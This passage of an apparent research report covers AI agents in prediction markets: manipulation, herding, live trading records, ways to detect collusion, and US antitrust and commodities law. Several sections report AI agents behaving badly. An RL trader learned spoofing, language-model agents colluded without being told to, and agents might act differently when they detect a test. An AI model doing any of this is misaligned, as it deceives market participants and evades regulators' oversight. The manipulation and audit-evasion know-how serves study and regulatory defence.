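This assumes that the other traders' own estimates are correct and that the whale doesn't run out of money. For a whale with 10 percent of the money and a valuation 30 points too high, the results are:

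| Weight that other traders give the price | Price error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 points |
| 0.5 | 5.5 points |
| 0.9 | 15.8 points |
| 1 | 30 points |

In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, traders who took the market price as their belief undid none of a shock to the price. Traders who ignored the price when forming their beliefs undid about 40 percent of it, and stopped there because they were cautious and had limited money.

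### When the followers are AI agents

People probably differ in how much they rely on the market price, and those who rely on it least can correct its errors, but copies of one language model may all rely on it to much the same degree. A manipulator could also rent the model and privately test how it reacts to a sudden price change before risking any money, which they couldn't do with a crowd of strangers.

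How the agents use the price determines whether a manipulator can profit from them. Suppose the right price is 0.50 and b is 100. The manipulator buys 40.5 shares for 22.3, raising the price to 0.60. If a trend-following program then buys until the price reaches 0.70, the manipulator can sell its shares for 26.6 and keep 4.3 whatever the outcome. An agent that gives equal weight to the price and to its own estimate of 0.50 would instead value the contract at 0.55 and sell until the price fell to 0.55. The manipulator could then sell its shares for only 20.3, losing 2.1. Agents that average the price into their estimates make a distortion last longer, which helps a manipulator with an outside reward, but the manipulator can make a trading profit only from agents that chase price movements.

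In experiments with language models, Hansen and Lee's agents mostly ignored earlier trades, while some of the models in *Machine Spirits* followed trends far above the correct value. Galanis opened markets at 0.30, 0.50 or 0.70, which is similar to manipulating the starting price. On average, the opening price had no detectable effect on accuracy, but it did matter in the hardest puzzle, where agents struggled to infer what the others knew. An agent may therefore be easiest to mislead when it can work out little on its own. False commentary could add to the effect of a trade, as it did in Ross and colleagues' simulated market.

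### Would an agent learn to manipulate by itself?

An AI trader has already done this in a simulated stock market. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) describes a reinforcement-learning trader that was trained only to maximise profit and learned to spoof, which means placing orders to give a false impression of supply or demand.

The evidence from prediction markets is weaker. Begin and colleagues instructed their saboteurs to bet against the truth. Galanis told some agents to maximise profit over all remaining rounds, which gave them a reason to bluff, but their markets were no more or less accurate than those of agents told to consider only the current round. The agents withheld information in their public messages but seemed unable to plan across rounds, which bluffing requires because the trader accepts a loss now for a larger gain later.

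That inability may not last, particularly in agents that learn from trading. Price wars also lose money before they make any, and Tran and Yu's small models learned to wage them after the researchers forced the models to try some. A developer could teach agents to manipulate a market in the same way, without mentioning manipulation, by rewarding them for trading profits in a simulator full of trend-following programs.

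## What have AI traders done in live markets?

AI agents already trade with real money on both large prediction exchanges. But most published research covers either automated trading of all kinds or agents that the researchers set up themselves.

### Products on sale

In September 2026 the investing app Public began offering its customers AI agents that trade Kalshi's event contracts. As Grigera Naón (2026) explains in *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*, a customer describes a strategy, the app's AI turns it into fixed rules, and those rules run as ordinary code once the customer approves them. The language model doesn't decide each trade, so experiments in which models choose every order are a poor guide to how these agents behave. The agents could still act alike if the AI wrote similar rules for many customers, because those rules would trigger trades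 at about the same price.

Robinhood (2026) lets customers' own agents choose each order. At launch in May, the agents could trade only shares, but the company promised to add event contracts later. It warns customers that it doesn't supervise or audit the agents. Polymarket's users have had a similar option since at least the spring. Finance Magnates' *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* describes one product, Polystrat, as an autonomous agent that trades on Polymarket around the clock for its owner.

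*What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) reports that trading volume on Kalshi was about $142 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly half of it in parlays, which combine several bets into one. The share of that volume that AI agents account for is unknown, but even a small share would be a lot of money.

### Counting machines

The most detailed count covers automation in general. *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026), by the data company Bitquery, examined 1.65 billion trades by 2.3 million Polymarket wallets between September 2025 and August 2026. It classified a wallet as machine-run if, in at least one month, the wallet placed orders in all 24 hours of some day and typically waited less than a minute between orders. These wallets were 0.5 percent of the total, but they made 63 percent of the trades and accounted for 28 percent of the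 money.

These figures can't serve as even a rough estimate of AI trading. Most of the machine-run wallets could be simple scripts without a language model. A language-model agent that runs every half hour to read the news would fail the one-minute test, so Bitquery would count it as an ordinary trader. The true share of AI trading could therefore be higher or lower than 28 percent.

In this count, machine-run wallets accounted for 55 percent of the money in markets with less than 15 minutes left, but only 16 percent in markets with more than a week left. People or slower programs therefore mostly set the price of a forecast for next month.

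Trading on Kalshi is also highly concentrated. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) analysed its election markets during the last month of the 2024 US campaign. Users with more than 5,000 trades were 0.2 percent of users but accounted for 78.7 percent of the volume. They averaged at least 150 trades a day over the 33 days, and Crane and Strumpf conclude that they were either watching the market constantly or trading by algorithm.

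A trading algorithm need not involve AI. A program that adjusts its bids and asks by formula can make thousands of trades a day, and firms ran such programs long before language models existed. A single large order can also produce many trades if it matches many small ones. Lower trade counts are even weaker evidence of AI use. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that 11 percent of about 12,000 Polymarket accounts made 1,000 or more trades in six weeks, which a person could do by making about 24 trades a day.

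Concentration matters because a few dominant traders can coordinate more easily than thousands of small ones. It didn't noticeably harm Kalshi's forecasts of the 2024 presidential race, which were more accurate than those of three poll-based models. But a single race is weak evidence, since whichever forecaster gave the winner the highest chance would have scored best. In 24 House of Representatives races, which attracted only $236,000 in total, one of the poll-based models was more accurate than Kalshi.

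### Six models with $10,000 each

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest record of language models trading on real exchanges. Six leading models each had $10,000 to trade on Kalshi for 57 days, from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices and its own positions, could search the web and make notes, and decided whether to trade. All six had the same instructions, search tool and list of 29 contract series. From 9 February they also traded with real money on Polymarket, where they could look for markets themselves.

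| Model | Trades on Kalshi | Return on Kalshi, 57 days | Trades on Polymarket | Return on Polymarket, four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | −16.0% | 95 | −0.1% |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | 424 | −20.0% | 18 | −1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | −20.5% | 127 | −0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | −25.9% | 86 | −2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | −30.5% | 155 | −1.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | −30.8% | 0 | 0.0% |

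The models lost much less on Polymarket, where their average return was −1.1 percent. Zhang and colleagues can't tell whether the models chose better markets there or found more favourable prices. The models also traded there for half as long and made far fewer trades.

Trading costs could explain the six losses on Kalshi, which look like a shared error. Traders often face a gap of two to five cents between the buying and selling price, and they also pay fees. Agents that knew no more than the market would all lose money this way, even if they disagreed with each other.

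Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the models held the same positions. The models can't have traded identically, since Grok 4.20 won on 53 percent of the weather positions it held until they settled and Grok 4.1 Fast on 16 percent. On 11 February, Grok 4.20 lost 9 percent of its account within six hours as several related positions settled against it, the largest such drop in the study. Claude Opus 4.5 had its worst day on the same date, though it lost only 2.6 percent. The timing hints that the two models were exposed to the same risks, but one shared bad day could easily be a coincidence.

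The models did end up in the same kind of market. Weather contracts made up between 71 and 97 percent of the positions each model held to settlement, although only five of the 29 series were about weather. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the list of markets they gave the models. Daily temperature markets settle far more often than one on an Academy Award, so agents that trade whatever is available will accumulate many temperature contracts.

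The experiment's design leaves little room for collusion or copying. Each agent ran separately and couldn't see the others' accounts. Its trades were also too small to move prices, so it had nothing to gain by limiting them and no way to punish a rival. However, all six agents could have followed the same market price or misread the same forecast. Separating those two causes would require comparing the models' positions and reasons contract by contract, which is possible because Zhang and colleagues kept every trade and the reasoning behind it.

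In an earlier test, *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025), 21 models used live prices and news for 50 days to divide imaginary money among ten Polymarket contracts and, separately, among US stocks. The models differed in what they held and how much risk they took. They could still have shared errors, because a cautious model and a bold one can bet different amounts on the same wrong outcome.

### One model in 3,505 accounts

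The largest record of agents running on a single model comes from cryptocurrency trading. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe two systems that their company, DX Research Group, built and ran. They therefore have an interest in presenting the systems favorably, but many of their findings are unflattering. For example, only 16 percent of the accounts in the first system made a profit.

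That system ran for 21 days from 26 February 2026. Users put real money into 3,505 accounts, each managed by a copy of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. About every five minutes, each copy chose to buy, sell or wait. Users could adjust five settings, such as appetite for risk, and write a strategy in plain language. The copies traded 12 memecoins, which are tokens with no business or event behind them. A memecoin never settles at a true value, so the trades can show how similarly copies of a model behave but not how well they forecast.

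On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within one hour, with 441 purchases in the busiest minute. By comparison, the whole fleet averaged about 600 blockchain actions an hour across all 12 tokens.

The copies may have judged the same market data in the same way, chased a price that other agents were pushing up, or followed instructions from many users who had heard about the token. Barton and colleagues call the fleet's behaviour strongly social, but separate reactions to the same information would produce the same burst. Collusion is the least likely cause, because colluding buyers would have bought slowly to keep the price down, while these agents bid against one another and drove it up.

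Running on the same model may not be enough to produce such a burst. In a later test, Barton and colleagues gave models saved market situations from their second system and required the models to trade. When they repeated each situation three times, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35 percent of cases, and two Qwen3.7 models changed theirs in roughly 90 to 95 percent. Copies of some models therefore make different choices when they have many options and no strong reason to prefer one. The test used different Qwen models and about 100 assets instead of 12, so it can't establish what happened on 1 March, but its results make it more likely that something specific drew the agents to that token.

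The accounts' holdings also grew more alike over the three weeks. Barton and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tokens that two accounts both hold by the number that at least one of them holds. The average across all pairs rose from 0.304 to 0.473. For two accounts with five tokens each, that would mean going from a little over two shared tokens to a little over three.

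The game's rules could explain this increase without any copying. At intervals, the system removed the weakest token, so the agents had fewer to choose from. If every account picked five tokens at random, the average index would be 0.28 with 12 tokens available and 0.47 with eight. Testing whether the agents converged more than this would require comparing their portfolios with random ones drawn from the same shrinking list.

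Their count of mass selling needs a similar comparison. They recorded 3,878 times when at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes, but the fleet averaged about 100 actions every ten minutes, so ten sellers is a low threshold.

### A list that steered the agents

The second system, which began in June 2026, provides better evidence of a cause. Around 100 agents at a time traded perpetual futures, contracts that track an asset's price and have no expiry date. Most ran on the same Qwen model and traded with imaginary money. Their prompts listed nine assets: the three with the largest gains, the three with the largest losses and the three most heavily traded.

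Agents opened 46.5 percent of their positions in assets on the list, compared with the 8.9 percent expected if they had chosen at random from all available assets. Large price movements might attract traders even without the list, so Barton and colleagues compared assets on either side of the cut-off. The agents opened 290 positions in the asset with the third-largest gain, which appeared on the list, and 160 in the one with the fourth-largest, which didn't. After adjusting for the general decline in interest further down the ranking, they estimate that appearing on the list multiplied an asset's chance of selection by 1.75 (uncertainty range 1.49 to 2.06).

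Third and fourth place differ little in any other way, so the display very probably caused the jump. Part of the cause was a developer's decision to show three assets instead of four, though anyone who saw only the trades might have blamed herding or a shared flaw in the model. The developer could address this by showing each agent a different selection, which wouldn't require new models or more traders.

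Showing agents a list of top gainers can also start a herd. An asset reaches the list because others have been buying it, and the list then attracts more buyers. Agents opened positions after a rise of more than 0.75 percent in an hour about 2.5 times as often as they would have by chance, and prices did not clearly rise further over the next four hours. A forecasting agent could behave the same way if its prompt lists the questions whose odds have moved most.

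### Copying on purpose

Researchers usually have to infer herding, but some Polymarket users openly pay to copy other traders. Polymarket settles trades on a public blockchain, so anyone can see what a given wallet buys. According to the cryptocurrency news site ChainCatcher, trading services such as Kreo and PolyCop let customers copy chosen wallets automatically. Automated copying makes bot counts harder to interpret, because they include the accounts of people who have only told a program whom to follow.

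In *Beyond Profit Rankings*, Jia and Sun (2027) estimated the profits of 1.5 million Polymarket wallets. More than two thirds had lost money, while the top 1 percent had made 89 percent of all the gains. A newcomer might reasonably choose to copy one of the top wallets rather than research each question.

Picking a wallet worth copying is difficult because luck can look like skill. Someone who buys ten contracts that all depend on the same election can win ten times with one lucky guess. In simulations by Jia and Sun, 12.5 to 39.4 percent of the wallets identified as skilled were false positives when the statistical test ignored such links, compared with less than 1 percent when it accounted for them. A copier also trades later than the original wallet, often at a worse price, and pays its own fees.

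Copying makes a price look better supported than it is. If 50 programs copy one wallet, 51 buyers seem to agree, but only the wallet's owner has considered the evidence. The owner can also exploit the followers, as a manipulator can exploit trend-following programs, and can attract more followers by building a good record first.

When traders follow one another, the effect on the forecast depends on whom they follow. *Classifying Insider Trading Risk*, by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, studied Polymarket's markets on major military events. Wallets with insider-like betting patterns consistently bet first, followed by large traders and by wallets that seemed at least partly automated. The early wallets earned the highest returns on their bets, but the followers took most of the total profit.

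If the first wallets had inside knowledge, the programs that followed them moved the price towards the truth faster than the insiders could have alone, but if the leader was just lucky, those programs would have spread a mistake. The order of the bets doesn't prove copying, because slower traders may have been reacting to the same leak. The Collective says only that the pattern is consistent with traders watching the blockchain and following what they see.

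### Signs of collusion

None of these records reports tacit collusion between AI agents in a live prediction market. This is only weak evidence that there was none, because none of the researchers tested for it by making an agent depart from the group's behavior and watching how its rivals responded.

Some of the conditions for collusion exist on Polymarket. The typical machine-run wallet in Bitquery's count traded in 2,925 separate markets over four months, so the same programs have many chances to encounter each other again. Polymarket's public ledger also shows which wallet made each trade, so programs can identify a cheat, which cartel members in Kyle's model can't do.

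Profits offer a rough test for collusion, because if machines were widely colluding at the public's expense, they should have made money as a group. Bitquery added up the results for markets that both opened and settled within nine days in August 2026. The 3,362 machine-run wallets lost about $473,000 before fees and $2.8 million after them, and 34 percent finished ahead, compared with 38 percent of other wallets. This is evidence against widespread collusion among machines in those markets. But the total includes thousands of unrelated programs, so it could hide the profits of two or three that had learned to cooperate in a single series.

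## How can collusion and herding be detected, and what do market rules forbid?

When 1,544 copies of one model bought the same memecoin within an hour, no one could tell why from the trading record alone. How far an investigator can narrow down the cause depends on which records they can see. Anyone can study the trades on a public exchange. The exchange may also know which accounts share an owner, but usually only an agent's operator has a log of its decisions.

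### With trades alone

Competition authorities use screens to look for cartels. These are statistical tests that pick out markets worth investigating. In *Detecting Cartels* (2008), the economist Joseph Harrington describes several kinds. Some check for behaviour that is inconsistent with competition, or for a sudden change that might mark the start of a cartel. Others compare the suspected firms with firms that probably compete. Unusually steady prices are a common warning sign.

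AI agents could show these warning signs without colluding. A program that always adds the same markup produces very steady prices whether or not it has a rival. An update to a popular model could also suddenly change how thousands of agents trade, which would look like a cartel forming.

Investigators can also check whether rivals' bids rise and fall together in ways that public information doesn't explain. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, show why examining each bidder separately isn't enough. Suppose two agents each bid between $0.60 and $0.80 for a contract, with every price in that range equally likely. A seller who takes the higher bid gets an average of $0.733 if the bids are independent, but $0.70 if the agents always bid the same amount. Each agent's own bids follow the same distribution in both cases, so a test that examines one agent at a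 time can't detect the difference, even with unlimited data.

Xu and colleagues call this a conspiracy even when neither firm knows their agents are linked. Strictly speaking, it is error correlation, because nobody punishes an agent that bids differently. In an auction experiment with 20 language models, they found a leftover correlation of 0.053 between agents running the same model with different prompts, and almost none between agents running different models.

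In many real markets, a screen would miss a correlation that small. Xu and colleagues also examined 77,684 bids by companies competing to assemble blocks of transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. Ordinary pairs of bidders were so correlated that a screen would need a threshold between 0.50 and 0.81 to limit false alarms to 5 percent. More data wouldn't lower that threshold, because the bids really do move together. The calculation treats those pairs as honest, so the threshold is too high if some were colluding.

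### Measuring herding

The standard measure of herding comes from Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny (1992), who studied whether pension funds buy and sell the same stocks at the same time. Let B be the number of funds that bought a stock in some period, S the number that sold it, and p the share of buyers across all stocks. The measure is

H = |B/(B + S) − p| − A,

where A is the average imbalance that chance would produce if each fund decided independently and bought with probability p. Suppose ten AI agents trade a contract, eight buying and two selling, and half of the agents' trades across all contracts are purchases. The imbalance is |0.8 − 0.5| = 0.30. Ten tosses of a fair coin produce an average imbalance of 0.123, so H is 0.177. The pension funds' average was only 0.027.

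An investigator has to apply the measure to a chosen group, such as accounts that seem to be automated, because purchases and sales always balance across the whole market. Despite its name, the measure captures agreement, whatever the cause. In a long series of cargo-ship markets where good and bad news are equally common, H would be 0.377 if all ten agents traded on the same side, whether they were right, shared an error or were colluding. In the herding version, the first two agents trade and the other eight leave the price where it is. With only two traders, chance produces an average imbalance of 0.25, which leaves H at 0.25, so the only version with real herding gets the lowest score.

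### Testing whether prices move too little

Collusion, caution and some shared errors all keep the price too close to where it started. An investigator can check for this by comparing prices after news arrives with how often the events happen. If cargo-ship contracts stop at $0.70 but 85 percent of those ships arrive on time, about 65 settled markets would usually be enough to detect the gap. Unlike the herding measure, this test clears agents that stopped at $0.70 because that was the right price.

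However, the test tends to miss herding. Over many ships, about 70 percent of those whose first two reports are favourable arrive on time, so a price based on those two reports is right on average even though it ignores the other eight. The test can also miss a cartel, because collusion in Kyle's model makes prices less informative without biasing them. The market maker sets the price at its best estimate given the orders it sees, so contracts priced at $0.65 pay out 65 percent of the time whether the informed traders compete or collude.

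Fees and delayed payouts can cause false alarms. A trader who could earn 5 percent a year elsewhere would pay no more than $0.81 for a contract with an 85 percent chance of paying $1 in a year. The price would look too low even though no trader was holding back.

### With links between accounts

Data on who traded with whom can be used to look for wash trading, in which one person or a coordinated group trades back and forth to make a market look active. Wash trading needn't move the price, but it makes the market's forecast look better supported. It could also attract AI agents that choose markets by trading volume.

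Four researchers at Columbia University, Sirolly, Ma, Kanoria and Sethi (2025), developed a method for finding it in Polymarket's public ledger. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Give each wallet a score for how much it tends to open and close positions instead of holding them until the market settles.
2. Recalculate each wallet's score to take account of the scores of the wallets it traded with.
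3. Repeat this until the scores settle down.
4. Count trades between wallets that still have high scores as likely wash trades.

Suppose wallets A and B pass the same contracts back and forth, while wallet C is an honest market maker that buys from some people and quickly sells to others. All three get high scores at first. When each wallet's score also depends on its trading partners' scores, C's score falls because most of its customers hold their contracts and so have low scores. A and B keep their high scores because they trade mainly with each other.

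The researchers estimated that wash trading made up about a quarter of Polymarket's volume over roughly three years. The weekly share peaked at nearly 60 percent in December 2024, fell below 5 percent by May 2025 and was back to about 20 percent in October. No list of proven wash trades exists to check these figures against. The method could wrongly flag two legitimate high-speed programs that often trade with each other, and it could miss a wash trader who holds contracts until settlement.

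The method finds accounts that trade with each other, but colluding agents don't have to. The ten agents in the cargo-ship cartel, for example, all buy from the public. Links between accounts can still show how many independent traders a market has. When Xu and colleagues grouped 40 Ethereum bidding identities by operator, they found only 23 operators. The grouping made the Herfindahl index, a measure of concentration equal to the sum of squared market shares, about three and a half times as large. Xu and colleagues recommend that regulators count independent decision-makers rather than try to prove a conspiracy, since one company may lawfully run several identities. Similarly, a company with access to its agents' forecasts could monitor N_eff.

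### With each agent's decisions

If an investigator can see every choice an agent made, they can ask how much more it would have earned by choosing differently. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, turn this into an audit. Let aₜ be the agent's action in round t and uₜ(a) what it would have earned from action a, with its rivals' actions held fixed. Its calibrated regret over T rounds is

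R = the largest value, over all replacement rules σ, of (1/T) Σ [uₜ(σ(aₜ)) − uₜ(aₜ)].

A replacement rule changes every instance of one action into another, such as "whenever you bid $0.70, bid $0.71 instead". An agent passes if its regret shrinks towards zero as it gains experience.

In the cargo-ship cartel, each agent could have expected to make $125 more a week by bidding $0.71, so its regret is $125 a week and it fails the test. The threat of retaliation doesn't reduce this regret, because the calculation holds the rivals' bids fixed. If all ten agents bid the full $0.85, none could have done better, so they all pass.

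The replacement rules matter because comparing an agent only with the best single action can miss collusion. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, one of two sellers can tell which customers are unwilling to pay much. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same high price its rival charges. No single price would have earned it more, so the simpler comparison does not detect the collusion. The full audit does, because the seller would have earned more by replacing every 0.66 price with 0.60.

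An agent can pass the audit regardless of what its rivals do. The audit also allows agents' prices to move together, since competing hotels, for example, should all charge more when demand is high. But it requires knowing what other actions would have earned, so agents may have to try some of those actions occasionally and record the probability of each choice.

### What a pass shows

Passing shows that the agent's choices were close to the best available for some plausible costs and beliefs. A seller could therefore pass by acting as though its costs were higher than they are. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) reports experiments in which a regulator that knew very little about a seller's costs could fail to detect prices above the competitive level.

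In a prediction market, the agent's private probability estimate takes the place of the seller's cost. If the ten cartel members claimed to value the contract at $0.71, an auditor who accepted that claim would pass all their $0.70 bids as sensible, because an agent that raised its bid to $0.71 would expect no profit.

In prediction markets, an auditor can check agents' beliefs against outcomes because contracts settle. After about 70 settled markets, the auditor could usually tell that the ships arrive 85 percent of the time rather than 71 percent. But if the auditor then calculates regret from actual results, ten honest agents that had all misread the reports and really did value the contract at $0.70 would also have a regret of $125 a week. This test would therefore fail honest agents with a shared error, while a test that takes the agents' beliefs on trust can let a cartel pass.

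Q-learners that stopped placing large orders after bad luck would also fail, since they could earn more by trading more. Hartline and colleagues accept this because they consider such an algorithm bad whether or not it colludes. However, an agent that herds can pass, because the replacement rules depend on what the agent did, not on the evidence it ignored, and always buying or always selling at the herd's price might have earned no more.

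An audit for agents that are supposed to cooperate needs a different benchmark. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a group of agents lowers a team's result compared with the result when nobody colludes. When pairs of agents had a private channel, most of the 19 models tested tended to collude without being told to. Agents also often made plans in their messages to collude but didn't carry them out.

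A company could use this approach for a team of forecasters that it rewards for accuracy, but it would have to choose the team's goal carefully. If the goal is total trading profit, a perfect cartel has no regret, while agents that compete look like poor teammates. A team can also fall short of its goal because some members are incompetent.

Researchers have also tried to detect collusion from an agent's full strategy, meaning how it would respond in every situation. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) identifies five such measures that closely track collusion and require no demand data. Language models lack the table from which a Q-learner's full strategy can be read.

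The agents' written reasoning is unreliable evidence of collusion, as *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) concludes from experiments with pricing agents.

The table shows whether each method would normally raise an alarm for each cause.

| Method | Enforced collusion | Learning bias | Herding | Shared errors | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated bids | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Traders react to the same news |
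| Herding measure | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Traders correctly take the same side |
| Test for prices that move too little | Usually | Usually | Rarely | If they keep the price near its start | Fees, or money tied up until settlement |
| Wash-trading detection | No | No | No | No | Fast programs often trade with each other |
| Regret audit using settled results | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Yes | A run of bad luck |

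None of these methods can identify enforced collusion specifically. Forcing one agent in a copy of the market to depart from the group's behavior, as Tran and Yu did, can show whether its rivals retaliate.

### What antitrust law reaches

US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing on prices, but tacit collusion without an agreement is largely lawful. Hartline and colleagues trace this position through several court decisions, including a 1993 case in which the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". Courts can infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence, but they require more than parallel behaviour, partly because a remedy is hard to devise. In a 1988 case, Judge Stephen Breyer asked how a court could order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions when setting prices.

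By this standard, the cargo-ship cartel would probably be lawful if the agents had learned to hold back by themselves, and unlawful if their operators had agreed on it. A supplier that sells the same agent to competitors runs a greater legal risk. Hartline and colleagues note that current law forbids a third party to coordinate competitors through an algorithm known to produce prices above the competitive level. Sharing private data is also risky. According to Keppo and colleagues, a 2026 settlement between the US Department of Justice and RealPage, which makes rent-setting software, targeted the use of competitors' nonpublic information.

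California and New York went further in 2025 by passing laws on pricing algorithms, and Congress has considered one. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, object that such measures try to stop even implicit exchanges of information between algorithms. They prove that in some games, algorithms from a broad class can't learn to make full use of what they observe unless their actions come to carry useful information about one another. A strict ban on such exchanges could therefore rule out algorithms that compete well. The proof relies on specially constructed games, so it doesn't show how often a ban would do harm in practice.

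### What commodities law forbids

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates event contracts in the United States. The law it enforces forbids manipulation, wash trades and spoofing. Under that law, exchanges may list only contracts that are not easy to manipulate, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's guide, *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don’t Predict (and Those Who Do)*. They must also watch for manipulation and price distortion, and protect traders from abusive practices.

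In 2026 the CFTC concentrated on misconduct by people. In February it issued an advisory about two cases of insider trading and fraud on Kalshi, according to Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* (2026). Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks* reports that the agency also warned exchanges about markets on whether a person will say certain words or attend an event. Such markets are easy to manipulate because one person can decide the outcome.

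The CFTC bases its insider-trading cases on Rule 180.1, an anti-fraud rule finalized in 2011 and modelled on a securities rule. The lawyer Tamara de Silva (2026) argues in *CFTC Trading Rule Can't Police Prediction Markets Yet* that the rule is not ready for this use.

Rules that depend on intent are hard to apply when the trader is a program. Proving price manipulation has traditionally required showing that someone meant to create an artificial price, and an order counts as spoofing only if the trader intended to cancel it. The reinforcement-learning trader that discovered spoofing in a simulated stock market was not told to deceive anyone. In a real case, a regulator would probably have to show what the program's operator knew or intended.

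The CFTC proposed detailed rules for automated trading in 2015 but withdrew them in 2020. It instead adopted general principles that require exchanges to prevent, detect and limit disruptions caused by electronic trading. In December 2024, its staff reminded firms that their existing duties apply when they use AI.

In November 2026, the CFTC announced a rule that requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities and takes effect on 29 January 2027, according to *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026). This should make it easier for investigators to find accounts with a common owner. But an owner's name doesn't show which model is trading, so thousands of customers whose agents run on one model could still look like independent traders.

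On 4 December the CFTC approved another rule, on when event contracts involving certain activities are against the public interest (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026). The rule concerns what the contracts are about, not coordination between the programs that trade them.

Neither antitrust nor commodities law forbids herding or shared errors. Traders may copy other traders, and any number of them may rent the same model. If either makes a forecast wrong, people who rely on it usually have no offence to report.

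### Should AI agents need a certificate?

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) proposes closing the gap in antitrust law by having regulators assume that AI agents which reason before acting will collude. Firms would have to show otherwise before letting these agents make market decisions. The paper argues that the law tolerates tacit collusion between people because they find it hard to sustain, while AI agents may find it easy and leave no evidence of intent.

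The supporting experiments used the same pricing game as Fish and colleagues, mostly with a small, 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. When told to maximise profit, two agents charged 1.67 on average and earned 44 percent of the extra profit available to a monopolist. When also told to avoid collusion, they charged 1.90, close to the monopoly price, but earned only 19 percent, so the instruction left both customers and firms worse off. GPT-5.4 responded better to instructions of this kind, so the failure may reflect the small model's limited abilities more than any tendency to collude.

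The proposal sets out four principles for a certificate:

- The tests stay private and change often, so that developers can't train agents to pass them.
- Examiners judge an agent by its prices and profits, not its stated intentions, and expect prices close to the competitive level.
- The agent faces copies of itself as well as programs known to compete or collude.
- The certificate covers one fixed prompt template, and further training or extra instructions make it void.

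Some critics of the proposal say that laboratory games exaggerate the danger. The proposal's answer is that real markets have stable competitors and predictable demand, which make collusion easier. That holds for some markets, but Keppo and colleagues found that collusion weakened when agents differed in patience, data or algorithm, as they often do in real markets. Critics also say that machines shouldn't face stricter rules than people who do the same thing lawfully. The proposal's answer is that lawmakers accepted tacit collusion because they couldn't prevent it, not because they approved of it.

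Hartline and colleagues point out that testing before use can cover only a small fraction of the situations an agent may meet. An agent might also behave differently when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. The certification proposal suggests looking for signs of this in the model's internal activity. Hartline and colleagues prefer to audit the data an agent records while trading, which avoids the problem but can catch collusion only after it has begun.

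A certificate based on prices and profits would also depend heavily on the market used for the test. Examiners would have to vary the market's depth to avoid being misled by fixed habits like those of Tran and Yu's Qwen3-8B traders.

The rule about fixed prompts would be a serious obstacle in prediction markets because many customers connect their own agents or describe a strategy in their own words, and each variation could need a new certificate.

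Certifying agents one at a time would also do nothing about shared errors. Copies of a model could all price competitively in every test and still misread the same news story. If only a few models earned certificates, traders would have fewer to choose from, which could make their errors more correlated.

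## How well does a market of AI agents combine what they know?

Even without collusion, herding or manipulation, a market can forecast badly if its traders can't work out what the others know. In theory, trading should reveal all their information under fairly general conditions. In experiments, AI agents manage this on simple puzzles but often fail on hard ones.

### When prices should reveal everything

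*Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) proves that for a broad class of contracts, called separable, the price ends up reflecting everything the traders jointly know. The result holds in every equilibrium, even if traders delay or disguise their information for profit, and it applies to both LMSR markets and a version of Kyle's market.

The contract on whether Alice's and Bob's coins both landed heads is separable. Alice values it at 0.50 after heads and at zero after tails, so an honest trade reveals what she saw. A contract that pays if the two coins match is not separable. Alice and Bob each value it at 0.50 whatever they saw, so neither has a reason to trade, and the price can stay at 0.50 forever even though together they know the answer.

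A contract is non-separable if, for some starting beliefs, every trader would consider the same price exactly right whatever their clue, even though the contract's value is still uncertain. The matching contract has such a price only when the coins are exactly fair. If each coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, Alice values the contract at 0.60 after heads and 0.40 after tails, so her trade reveals her coin. At 51 percent, the two values are 0.51 and 0.49, and fees or noise could easily hide the difference.

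The proof uses a hypothetical outsider who watches every trade and whose beliefs must eventually settle. If they settled while still leaving more than one value possible for the contract, then under separability at least one trader could expect to profit by correcting the price, and this expected profit would not shrink to zero. In equilibrium, no trader would keep passing up that profit, so the outsider's beliefs can settle only on the contract's true value.

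The same argument rules out a cartel that keeps the price wrong until the end, but not one that only delays the correct price. It is less conclusive for Kyle's market with a fixed number of equal rounds. Ostrovsky needed an extra condition for that market when several traders are informed, and he left open whether two fully informed traders could collude to keep the price wrong.

Many forecasting contracts are separable, including any whose value rises with the sum of the traders' clues. The cargo-ship contract is one, because the probability of arrival rises with the number of favourable reports. But the theorem also assumes that traders start from the same beliefs, know how everyone's clues are related, care only about expected profit and make no reasoning errors. If ten agents misread the same reports in the same way, the price can converge on their error.

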